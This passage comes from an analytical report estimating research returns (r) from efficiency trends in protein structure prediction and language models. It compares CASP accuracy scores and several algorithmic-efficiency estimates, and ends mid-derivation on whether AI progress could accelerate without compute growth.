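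The number of papers is a poor measure of the research behind language models, because much of that work is training models at companies, which paper counts don't measure directly. When Ho and Whitfill instead used OpenAI's staff and computing budget to measure research, their figures implied an r of about 0.96.

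## Protein structure and other fields scored by accuracy

The estimates of r for chess, vision, reinforcement learning and solvers are all based on some measure of efficiency. Many fields have no such measure. Their contests record how accurate the best program is, on a scale with a maximum, but not the resources it used. Protein structure prediction has an unusually long and careful record of accuracy, with a blind contest every two years since 1994. But comparing its progress with a nine-month doubling time requires converting accuracy into efficiency, and the choice of conversion can change r more than twentyfold.

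### How assessors score a predicted protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding the shape by experiment is slow, so biologists have long tried to compute it from the order of the amino acids. A contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) tests these attempts on proteins whose shapes are not yet public. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the shapes found by experiment, without knowing which team made each prediction.

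Their main score is GDT_TS, the global distance test, which Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. It is calculated by laying the predicted chain over the experimental one and comparing the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. The score is the average of the percentages of these atoms that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If those percentages are 40, 70, 90 and 100, the score is 75. A random model gets about 20 and a model with the right overall shape about 50. A model that scores above 80 also has most of the details right.

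The other common score, lDDT (local distance difference test), compares distances between atoms, so it doesn't require overlaying the model on the experimental structure. It uses pairs of atoms within 15 ångströms of each other in the experimental structure, and measures the share of those distances that the model reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The score is the average of the four shares, from 0 to 1. A model with two correct halves joined at the wrong angle can score badly on GDT_TS but well on lDDT.

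The practical limit is below the top of the scale because experimental structures contain errors. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, put the expected limit for GDT_TS at about 90, although many predictions have since passed it. For one protein in the 2020 contest, the best predictions fitted the laboratory measurements better than the experimental structure did.

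### From a long standstill to a plateau

Predictions for the hardest proteins, those with no relative of known structure to copy from, were essentially random in 1994. They improved until 2002 but then, according to Lupas and colleagues, improved little until 2016, when the best models scored around 40. In 2018 the best models scored above 60. DeepMind's AlphaFold led that year's contest, but it had the best model in only about a third of cases. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) found in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that several groups had improved substantially.

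In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins. The best models scored about 85 even on the hardest proteins, where other groups mostly scored below 60.

Scores have barely moved since. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports a small gain in 2022 and almost none in 2024, despite the arrival of AlphaFold 3. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least one team got the fold right in every case in 2024. CASP (2026), which organises the contest, described a "performance plateau" and turned the 2026 contest towards harder problems, such as antibodies bound to their targets. The news agency Xinhua reported that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single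 proteins that year (Mao and Yang, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*), but a ranking alone doesn't show whether accuracy rose.

### One record, several growth rates

Suppose a program improves from 80 points to 90. Its score has risen by an eighth, which is about a sixth of a doubling. Its shortfall from 100 has halved. Its typical error in distance has fallen from about 2.5 to 1.5 ångströms, roughly three quarters of a halving. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found 6.7 more points for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, the program's gain is equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

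The table applies such conversions to scores for the hardest proteins, rounded to 40 for 2016, 60 for 2018 and 85 for 2020. The last column shows the naive r for 2018–2020, assuming purely for illustration that research doubled every 18 months.

| Measure of progress | 2016–2018 | 2018–2020 | Naive r, 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score doubles every | 3.4 years | 4.0 years | 0.4 |
| Shortfall from 100 halves every | 3.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 |
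| Shortfall from 90 halves every | 2.7 years | 9 months | 1.9 |
| Equivalent computation doubles every | 2.4 months | 1.9 months | 9.3 |

Depending on the measure used, r for the same two contests ranges from well below the threshold to far above it. The direction of change is also uncertain, since growth slowed slightly in the raw score but sped up in every other row. A fit to the raw score would tend to give a higher β than a fit to the shortfall, although the underlying research is the same.

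Of the four units, only computation is the kind that the threshold of one requires, but this conversion is too crude to use. Thompson and colleagues' rate comes from five programs that differed in their methods as well as their computation. Computation alone probably adds fewer than 6.7 points, so each point may be worth more computation than the table implies. On the other hand, the last row attributes the whole gain to software, although newer programs also used more computation. How much more is unclear, because Thompson and colleagues give growth of fourfold a year in one place and about 2.5-fold in another, and the standard error of the lower figure is larger than the trend.

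The leap can nearly disappear under a different score. Before AlphaFold 2, teams usually predicted which amino acids touch each other and built the protein's shape from those contacts. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports that the best precision for contacts rose from 26.7% in 2014 to 74.4% in 2018, but only to 75.1% in 2020, the year of the breakthrough. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 2 to get the final structure right and had stopped optimizing the intermediate steps separately.

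Accuracy scores can also be made stricter. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* describes a variant, GDT_HA, that halves the four distance cutoffs. It separates good models from excellent ones, but it also has a maximum score, so it has the same problem.

### What an efficiency series would need

Vision research faced the same obstacle, because accuracy on ImageNet cannot exceed 100%, but Erdil and Besiroglu overcame it with a formula that relates accuracy to computation. For proteins, one could fix a target, such as AlphaFold 2's median score on the 2020 proteins, and find the least computation each later model needs to reach it.

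Two well-known successors to AlphaFold 2 illustrate the kinds of efficiency gain such a series could separate. OpenFold is an open reconstruction that outside researchers trained from scratch. Its design is nearly the same as AlphaFold 2's, so any saving would come mostly from better engineering. ESMFold replaces AlphaFold 2's search for related proteins before each prediction with a language model trained on protein sequences. Each prediction then takes less compute, but training the language model takes compute too. Running efficiency could therefore rise while training efficiency fell, so the two would need separate series.

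The models would also have to be equally accurate. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) compares recent programs on 18 protein complexes from the 2024 contest. AlphaFold 3 has an lDDT accuracy score of 0.83. ESMFold2 scores 0.78, or 0.82 with an add-on called SoupFold. A program that uses less computation but scores lower isn't necessarily more efficient. To find out whether it is, researchers would have to train each design at several sizes and plot accuracy against computation, as they do for language models.

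A team can rise in the rankings by making more predictions for each protein and choosing among them, but this takes more computation, so a series that tracks running efficiency must count every attempt. The lDDT figures above come from the most confident of 25 predictions for each complex. In 2024 one group supplied contestants with about 8,000 models for many of the proteins. The Tianjin team's 2026 system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among the results.

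Most of the necessary data are missing. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from the contests and could extract computation figures for only five programs. They got the figure for the first AlphaFold by multiplying an estimate for a different program by four. A usable series would need training computation, the computation used per prediction at each protein length, and test proteins absent from every program's training data. It would also need a rule for counting shared computation, because some later models were trained on structures that AlphaFold 2 predicted.

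Even with complete records, a series that used AlphaFold 2's accuracy as its target could not start before 2020. With a target of 60 points on hard proteins, it could start in 2018. Programs from the standstill years might not reach either target with any amount of computation. The gain over them would then be undefined, as it was for the problems that old mixed-integer solvers never finished.

Neither Erdil and colleagues nor Ho and Whitfill estimated r for protein structure. Thompson and colleagues considered an equation for the production of ideas, from the same family as the Jones law, but rejected it because it describes performance per unit of input and they had measured only performance.

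### How much computation explains

Thompson and colleagues estimated how closely performance follows computing power in five fields. For each field, they fitted a straight line between performance and the logarithm of computing power, then calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounts for.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Observations | Variation explained |
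|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error smaller by 0.30 to 0.36°F | 18 to 22 | 73% to 94% |
| Protein structure | 6.7 GDT_TS points | 5 | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration by BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 85% |

Better algorithms and faster computers arrived together, so the line's estimate of computing power's contribution includes gains from both. The calculation therefore can't show that software contributed only 12% of the progress in chess. The year alone explains 98% of the variation in the weather service's computing power, so anything that improved steadily over the same decades would also have correlated with it. The chess figures have a further problem because Thompson and colleagues measured computing power by the number of positions a program examines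 per second, which also rises when programmers write faster code.

Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by pointing to engineering tests, such as running the same weather model for longer and checking whether the forecast improves. Such tests establish that computation helps, but not its share of the progress. They also count the algorithm changes needed to exploit bigger computers as part of what computing power explains.

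The oil result is an unusually literal case of fishing out, since BP's success rate with a fixed amount of computation fell by about 14 percentage points a year as the easier wells ran out. Thompson and colleagues removed that trend first, so the 85% refers only to the remaining variation. It also covers only BP, because they had too little data for two other companies and distrusted the data for a third.

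Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, add researchers to the calculation. Their equation is

Y = A K^0.2 L^0.8

where Y is output, K the stock of US computing power, L the number of computer scientists and systems analysts, and A here is a constant for productivity. Doubling the computing power raises output by 15%, and doubling the workforce raises it by 74%. They compared the equation with six series: AI papers, AI patents, a language benchmark, ImageNet, chess ratings and a composite index built from thousands of benchmarks. It explains between 66% of the variation (ImageNet) and 93% (patents).

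These are respectable fits for an equation in which only A was free to vary. But Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents from the share of income that American research firms spend on pay, about 80%, assuming competitive markets and constant returns to scale, so the exponents don't measure returns to AI research. The equation also has no term like β. Output depends on the computers and people available that year, regardless of earlier discoveries, so the fit can't show whether progress is getting harder.

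Benchmark performance also grew much faster than the equation predicts. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, but the composite index and chess performance doubled every two and a half to three. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI's share of all computing rose, which their data on K don't capture. Nvidia's revenue, for example, went from 1% of US investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022. The choice of scale matters here too. Douglas and Verstyuk took logarithms of the ImageNet and language scores, which have a maximum, but treated chess ratings as already logarithmic. On their ImageNet scale, going from 70% to 99% accuracy is half a doubling, and later systems can add at most another 1%.

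In both studies, computation has a small exponent (0.02 to 0.11 in Thompson and colleagues' version) but is still the main source of progress, because computing power grew so fast. The findings also suggest that progress in these fields would have been much slower on fixed hardware, though neither study can show how much slower.

### Shared data and borrowed methods

Programs that predict protein structure learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures that experimental biologists built up over decades at a cost of billions of dollars. Counting only the field's researchers would leave out this input. Results for RNA, which has far fewer available structures, give some idea of how much the data matter. In 2024, deep learning still did no better on RNA than older methods, with no apparent improvement since 2022. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider the shortage of data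 the most likely reason, although RNA may also be harder to predict.

The methods behind the leap came largely from other fields. In 2018 teams treated the table of contacts as an image and applied networks developed for image recognition. AlphaFold 2 used attention, a technique from language processing that lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Because researchers in other fields had developed these ideas, an r based on protein researchers alone would be too high for 2016–2020. For 2002–2016 it would be close to zero on the raw score. Neither period's r is an obvious guide to returns in the period that follows.

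General-purpose AI systems now attempt to predict protein structures themselves. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) found that coding agents do this reasonably well when they can consult protein databases and far worse when they can't. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang) cites a benchmark on which general-purpose models beat the best automated methods of the early contests, but attributes their performance to remembering biological data. If so, these models too depend on past experimental results.

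After 2020, the ceiling on the accuracy score distorts any estimate of returns. Teams kept working while the median score stayed flat, which would appear as sharply diminishing returns under the Jones law. But predictions still improved where the score had room to rise. The share of poor predictions for single proteins fell, and accuracy on protein complexes jumped in 2022. Predicting complexes remains an unsolved problem. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy in 2024.

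Research effort can also fall as scores near their ceiling. Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (August 2026) that DeepMind had broken up the team after the system largely accomplished what it was built to do. In a statistical fit, such a drop in effort would look like a shortage of researchers, when in fact there was little left to gain in the score. The cost of reaching 90 points, by contrast, can keep falling for years after the score stops rising.

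## How fast language models become more efficient

Language models, unlike protein prediction, have several estimates of how quickly the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls. The estimates range widely, from efficiency growing by 9% a year to growing 60-fold a year. This gap is wider than the one between chess, vision and SAT solvers, even though all the estimates describe the same technology.

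A break-even rate makes them easier to compare. Tadepalli estimates that staff at the leading AI companies has grown by 0.86 log points a year since late 2022, which is a factor of about 2.4 (e^0.86). With staff as the research input, the naive estimate of r is above one if efficiency grows more than 2.4-fold a year, or doubles in less than about ten months.

### Training computation for a fixed level of performance

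The usual starting point is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates a model has for the next word of a text. As Tadepalli reports, they found that the training computation needed to reach a fixed perplexity halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate is equivalent to a 2.7-fold gain each year, slightly above the break-even rate, but the interval includes rates well below it.

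Perplexity leaves out much of what people want from a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead. No single benchmark covers many years, because models soon get nearly everything right, so they joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that model m's score on benchmark b is

score = S(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and S is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models. Models with scores on several benchmarks make it possible to place easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale.

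On this scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues combined this trend with data on training computation to separate the effect of better software from that of bigger training runs. According to Epoch AI's summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developers need about a sixth as much training computation each year as the year before to reach the same capability. A rough check gives a similar result, using the figures Tadepalli quotes of 0.30 units a year from software and 0.27 from computation. If training computation grew 4.5-fold a year, the software gain was equivalent to multiplying computation by 4.5^(0.30/0.27), or about 5.3, each year.

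Part of the difference between 2.7-fold and sixfold comes from what the two studies count. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then teach it to solve problems with reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures only the first stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had about the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity), so a study of perplexity would have found almost no progress between them. But their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the two models are 0.74 units apart, or about 16 months of progress at the usual pace.

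But o3 is also a reasoning model, so it needs more computation to run. If a new model needs ten times as much computation per task, the same hardware runs a tenth as many copies. Benchmark scores can therefore show a large gain in training efficiency while the number of automated researchers falls.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a far higher rate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, for models from 2023 to 2025. It draws a line through the models that each set a new record for reaching some capability with the least training computation. A commenter on the LessWrong version objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model that matched them with a normal amount looks like a huge advance. The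 commenter expects that excluding these two models would give a rate close to earlier estimates.

Even if the higher rate is right, it measures how fast followers catch up, and followers can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models. Automated researchers trying to improve on the best existing model would have much less to copy.

### Prices for running a model

Inference efficiency determines how many automated researchers the same hardware can run, and the main evidence on it comes from prices. Cottier and colleagues (2025), in Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on several benchmarks. According to Tadepalli, they found that this price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

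These figures are too high to use as efficiency rates, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper and when companies accept smaller profits. Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. For example, they can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, or overtraining, which gives a small model far more data than would be best if only training computation mattered. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) that a tenfold saving in running a model takes 10 to 100 times as much training computation. A company with fixed hardware couldn't keep making that trade.

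*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, removes some of these effects. It uses only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition between hosting companies should keep prices near costs. It then divides the price decline into a hardware part, about 1.3-fold a year, and an algorithmic part. For a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the algorithmic part is 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). That interval corresponds to an r between 0.5 and 2.2.

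Multiplying the two parts gives a total price decline of about fourfold a year, less than half the slowest rate that Cottier and colleagues found. So the hardware adjustment explains little of the gap between the two studies. The choice of models probably explains more, and so does the choice of target score, since the rate in *The Price of Progress* also depends strongly on the score. The rate depended on the target in computer vision too, where higher accuracy targets gave much shorter halving times.

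The estimate of 3.2-fold a year comes closest of all the rates for language models to measuring the right quantity. However, it is based on only a small set of models and about a year and a half of data, from April 2024 to November 2025. Because the method separates out only hardware, any savings that developers achieved through longer training also count as algorithmic progress.

### Where eleven years of gains came from

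A fall in the computation needed for a fixed perplexity doesn't show which discoveries caused it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations that would account for the 22,000-fold total gain in efficiency that the 2024 study reported for 2012 to 2023.

The researchers first trained small language models and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network during training) or the way the network keeps track of word order. For each change, they measured how much computation the model needed to reach the same loss (a measure of prediction error). Most changes altered this amount by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency over the older design, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient, because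 the improvements partly overlapped.

Adding published estimates for three innovations the paper didn't test raises the explained gain to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained. The three are better training data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text.

Their explanation for most of it is that some innovations save more computation in larger training runs. The main example is the change from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text in order and carries a running summary forward, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier word directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted

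L − 1.9 = kC^(−a)

where L is the loss, C is the training computation, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

To reach the same loss as a transformer trained with computation C, an LSTM needs computation proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage is the ratio of the LSTM's computation to its own, so it grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating the curves gives about 77-fold at the training budgets of 2017.

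An early transformer without the refinements made since 2017 had almost the same exponent as the modern one (0.089), so those refinements seem to reduce computation by about the same proportion at every scale.

The other gain that depends on scale came from dividing computation better between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in computation to train a larger model. Two years later, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that the model and its training data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that following the older advice wasted little computation at the small scales on which OpenAI had based it, but wasted more as training runs grew. They acknowledge that they don't know which rule most developers followed.

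The table shows how the gains combine at a training budget typical of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

| Source of gain | Efficiency gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Innovations that don't depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
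| Total | 3,360-fold | |

The total is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year, which is below the break-even rate. Tadepalli cites a higher total of 6,930-fold from the same study, but the revised paper gives 3,360-fold. The part that doesn't depend on scale is about 2.6-fold in both, or only 0.09 log points a year.

Most of the 3,360-fold gain is extrapolated from very small models to training runs many thousands of times larger, so a slight error in the exponents changes the estimate a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues held the loss measured at 10^16 operations fixed and changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That is 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year, a range that again includes the break-even rate. The researchers also warn that better tuning might improve the LSTM's exponent, because far fewer people have studied how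 to scale LSTMs than transformers.

The 22,000-fold estimate may be too high for a separate reason. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill (2025), who argues that in the historical data, models trained with more computation also tended to use better methods, which biases the estimate. Correcting for this might reduce the total about tenfold, which would lower the annual rate from 0.99 log points to roughly 0.77 and the naive r from 1.15 to 0.9.

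### Progress depends on the baseline

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains a series of modern transformers with mixture of experts, using more computation each time, and discovers nothing new. Efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over them grows with scale, but doesn't rise relative to ordinary transformers, because mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain in their calculation. If research grows at 0.86 log points a year, the naive r for these models is 0.57 with LSTMs as the baseline and zero with ordinary transformers.

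This matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stops growing. The 3,360-fold total overstates the gains possible without more hardware, since much of it appeared only because training budgets grew after researchers had invented the transformer. But the 2.6-fold remainder is too low, because it excludes the transformer, which would still have given a company with a fixed 2017 budget a gain of about 77-fold. Over eleven years, 77-fold is 0.39 log points a year, or 0.48 if the 2.6-fold gain is included. On this rough calculation, r is about 0.5.

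An older baseline exaggerates progress more than a recent one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with an invented example of a company that trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The company calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so its methods appear to have become 3.3 times as efficient. If it had used the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 operations, the 2025 methods could have matched that model with 2.5 × 10^25, making the 2026 methods 2.5 times as efficient. At the same rate of research growth, that correction lowers r from 1.40 to 1.07.

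Davidson concludes that the bias is small, because AI companies probably compare their methods every few months, when training budgets have grown only a little. The exponents for LSTMs and transformers support this reasoning. Tripling the training budget makes the transformer's advantage about 50% larger, whereas a thousandfold increase makes it about 15 times as large. But Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and the argument doesn't apply to estimates that use an LSTM as the baseline for a whole decade.

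### What AI companies have disclosed

Outside researchers have to estimate how much computation the leading companies use. The companies could settle part of the disagreement with their own figures, but so far they have released very few. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, also credited better algorithms with a large part of the recent gains, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Kaplan also writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations and that many used "considerably less".

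Kaplan's claim is about software's share of progress, and converting that share into a rate requires knowing how fast Anthropic's training computation grew. If software contributed more than half of the progress and training computation grew 4.5-fold a year, the naive r is above 1.7. If training computation hardly grew, software could have contributed nearly all of the progress while improving slowly. An upper limit of 10^26 operations doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

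The disclosure could change the sixfold estimate, which relies on estimates of training computation. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. If they were too high by the same factor every year, the trend stays the same. If the error grew over time, software has improved faster than sixfold a year.

OpenAI has published a different kind of data, its own perplexity measurements, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the figures for 13 models, all tested on text from OpenAI's codebase that was not in their training data. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

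This is the most recent measurement of progress in language models, but it doesn't measure efficiency, because loss falls with more computation or better data as well as with better algorithms. Converting the change in loss into computation would also require knowing the lowest loss that any model could reach on OpenAI's code. With the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers, reducing the loss above that minimum by 1% is equivalent to using about 11% more computation, so a small error in the minimum can change the answer considerably. Still, a sevenfold change of pace is a reason not to apply an average from 2012–2023 to 2026. If even part of the acceleration came from algorithms, the older rates are too low for today's models.

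### One rate of research growth, many values of r

The table keeps research growth at 0.86 log points a year and changes only the measure of efficiency. The pooled rate is a weighted average of four estimates that Tadepalli uses in a forecasting model.

| Measure of efficiency | Gain per year | Log points per year | Naive r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.09 | 0.10 |
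| All gains over an LSTM, at 2023 scale | 2.1-fold | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Tadepalli's pooled rate | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training computation for fixed perplexity | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Price at a fixed score, net of hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training computation for fixed capability | 6-fold | ln 6 = 1.79 | 2.08 |

Changing only the measure moves r from far below the threshold to twice the threshold. Even without the first row, the highest value is 2.4 times the lowest. The central estimates for chess, vision, reinforcement learning and linear programming differ by a smaller factor.

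Better experiments could reduce some of the disagreement, such as that over the true exponent for LSTMs. But much of it would remain even with perfect data, because the rows measure different things. Reinforcement learning can raise capability without changing perplexity, and distillation can make a model cheaper to run but more expensive to train. The price-based rate is the most suitable for counting automated researchers, but it is so uncertain that r could be above or below one.

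The periods don't match either. The growth in staff is measured from late 2022, while the perplexity study covers 2012 to 2023 and the price study begins in 2024. If research grew more slowly before 2022 than afterward, dividing the older efficiency rates by 0.86 makes r too low for the years they cover.

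## Borrowed ideas and compute as research inputs

To improve language models, employees of the leading AI companies use other people's ideas and test their own on stocks of chips that have grown faster than the workforce. Estimating r by dividing only by staff growth of 0.86 log points a year leaves out both inputs. Omitting borrowed ideas can make r too high or too low. Omitting compute usually makes it too high, and a forecast for fixed hardware then has to lower it.

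### Where a field ends

Anyone who counts the researchers behind a technology has to decide where the field ends. The choice matters most in a young field, where, as Erdil and colleagues note, a narrow count often grows much faster than a broad one. Suppose ten members of a 1,000-strong discipline work on a new specialty, and 90 of their colleagues then join them. The narrow count grows tenfold while the broad count stays at 1,000. The narrow count is right if the newcomers' earlier work was useless to the specialty, and the broad count is right if that work was as useful as what they do now.

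Sometimes neither count is possible. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their study of research productivity. They gave up because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and they didn't know how to add up the research behind them.

Language models also combine ideas from different fields. They commonly use residual connections, an idea that came largely from computer vision. These connections add a layer's input to its output so information can pass through a very deep network more easily. Ho and Whitfill's count of papers on natural language processing therefore misses some of the people who improved language models, as they acknowledge. Adding every vision paper wouldn't fix this, because many have nothing to do with language models.

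How far this distorts r depends on growth rates. Suppose that outside research makes up a share s of a field's effective research input and grows at a rate g_o, while the research in the count grows at g_c. The whole input then grows at (1 − s)g_c + s·g_o, so

estimated r / true r = 1 − s + s(g_o/g_c)

If the two growth rates are equal, their ratio is one and the estimate is right, no matter how much the field borrows. Chan and colleagues state the same condition in words. A constant delay before ideas cross from one field to another doesn't affect the estimate either, because steady exponential growth has the same rate now as five years ago.

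Borrowing ideas from outside makes a field look more productive than it is only if the outside research grows faster than the field's own. Suppose a field gets 40% of its research input from outside, and its own research grows at 0.8 log points a year. If the outside research grows at 1.2 log points a year, the estimate of r is 20% too high, and if it grows at only 0.3, the estimate is 25% too low. The estimate is probably too high for protein structure prediction in the period when it borrowed from deep learning, which was growing rapidly. It may be too low for language-model companies that borrow from universities.

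The formula also assumes that ideas arrive steadily. Borrowed ideas can arrive all at once, as NNUE did in computer chess, and an average over a short period then depends heavily on whether the period includes that arrival.

Erdil and colleagues consider it far too optimistic, for most fields, to expect that a researcher could choose between measures of research by testing which one best fits the Jones law, because often no measure predicts progress much better than assuming that research has no effect.

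### An estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute

Ho and Whitfill's second estimate for language models avoids paper counts. It treats research input as a combination of labour, L, and compute, K, at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. If efficiency, labour and compute all grow exponentially, the Jones law gives

r = g_A / (ε_K g_K + (1 − ε_K)g_L)

The denominator is a weighted average of compute growth and labour growth. The weight on compute growth, ε_K, is the percentage by which research input rises when compute rises by 1%.

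| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency, g_A | 1.1 log points a year (3.0-fold) | Studies of training efficiency in language models |
| Growth of compute, g_K | 1.3 log points a year (3.7-fold) | OpenAI's annual spending on compute |
| Growth of labour, g_L | 0.85 log points a year (2.3-fold) | OpenAI's staff numbers |
| Weight of compute, ε_K | 0.67 | Compute's share of OpenAI's research spending |

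The denominator is 1.15, which gives an r of about 0.96. If the denominator included only labour, the same efficiency growth would give an r of 1.29, so including compute lowers the estimate from above the threshold to below it.

Ho and Whitfill estimate the weight on compute, ε_K, from OpenAI's budget. In 2024 OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute's share was 59%. The share rises to about 75% if one counts only research staff, includes their equity, and uses a broader definition of research costs. Ho and Whitfill use the midpoint, 67%. A budget share can stand in for ε_K if the company spends its money well in competitive markets. Such a company keeps moving money towards whichever input adds more research per dollar, until an extra dollar adds the same amount of research on either input. At that point, 1% more of an input that takes 67% of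 the budget adds 0.67% to research.

The choice of weight hardly affects r, which is 0.99 with a compute share of 59% and 0.93 with a share of 75%. The growth of compute is a bigger worry, because spending understates it when chips are getting cheaper. If each dollar bought 1.3 times as much computation as the year before, and the figure of 1.3 log points doesn't already allow for that, r falls to 0.83.

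Tadepalli divides the rate of efficiency growth by staff growth alone to get 1.07, but warns that the model behind that figure can't show whether a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent an explosion. Dividing the same rate by 1.15 instead gives 0.80.

Counting only what happens inside OpenAI has the opposite drawback, since it leaves out the universities and other companies whose work OpenAI uses. Ho and Whitfill think staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so a broader count would raise r. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025 and a smaller share a year earlier, so OpenAI's compute must have grown faster than the world's.

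Suppose, for illustration, that universities supply a third of the effective research input and grow at 0.3 log points a year. Then r rises from 0.96 to 1.27. Nobody knows the real share, partly because there are no good records of academic research compute. One reason it might be small, which Ho and Whitfill mention, is that a method invented at a university may not work at the scale of the largest training runs.

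### What happens when compute stops growing

Even a correct r of 0.96 describes a period when compute was growing 3.7-fold a year. A software intelligence explosion has to manage without that growth. To see the effect, put both inputs into the Jones law:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)(K^ε L^(1−ε))^λ

Here ε is short for ε_K. Under full automation, L grows in proportion to A while K stays fixed, so the growth rate changes in proportion to A^((1−ε)λ−β). Progress speeds up only if (1 − ε)λ is larger than β, or in other words if

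(1 − ε)r > 1

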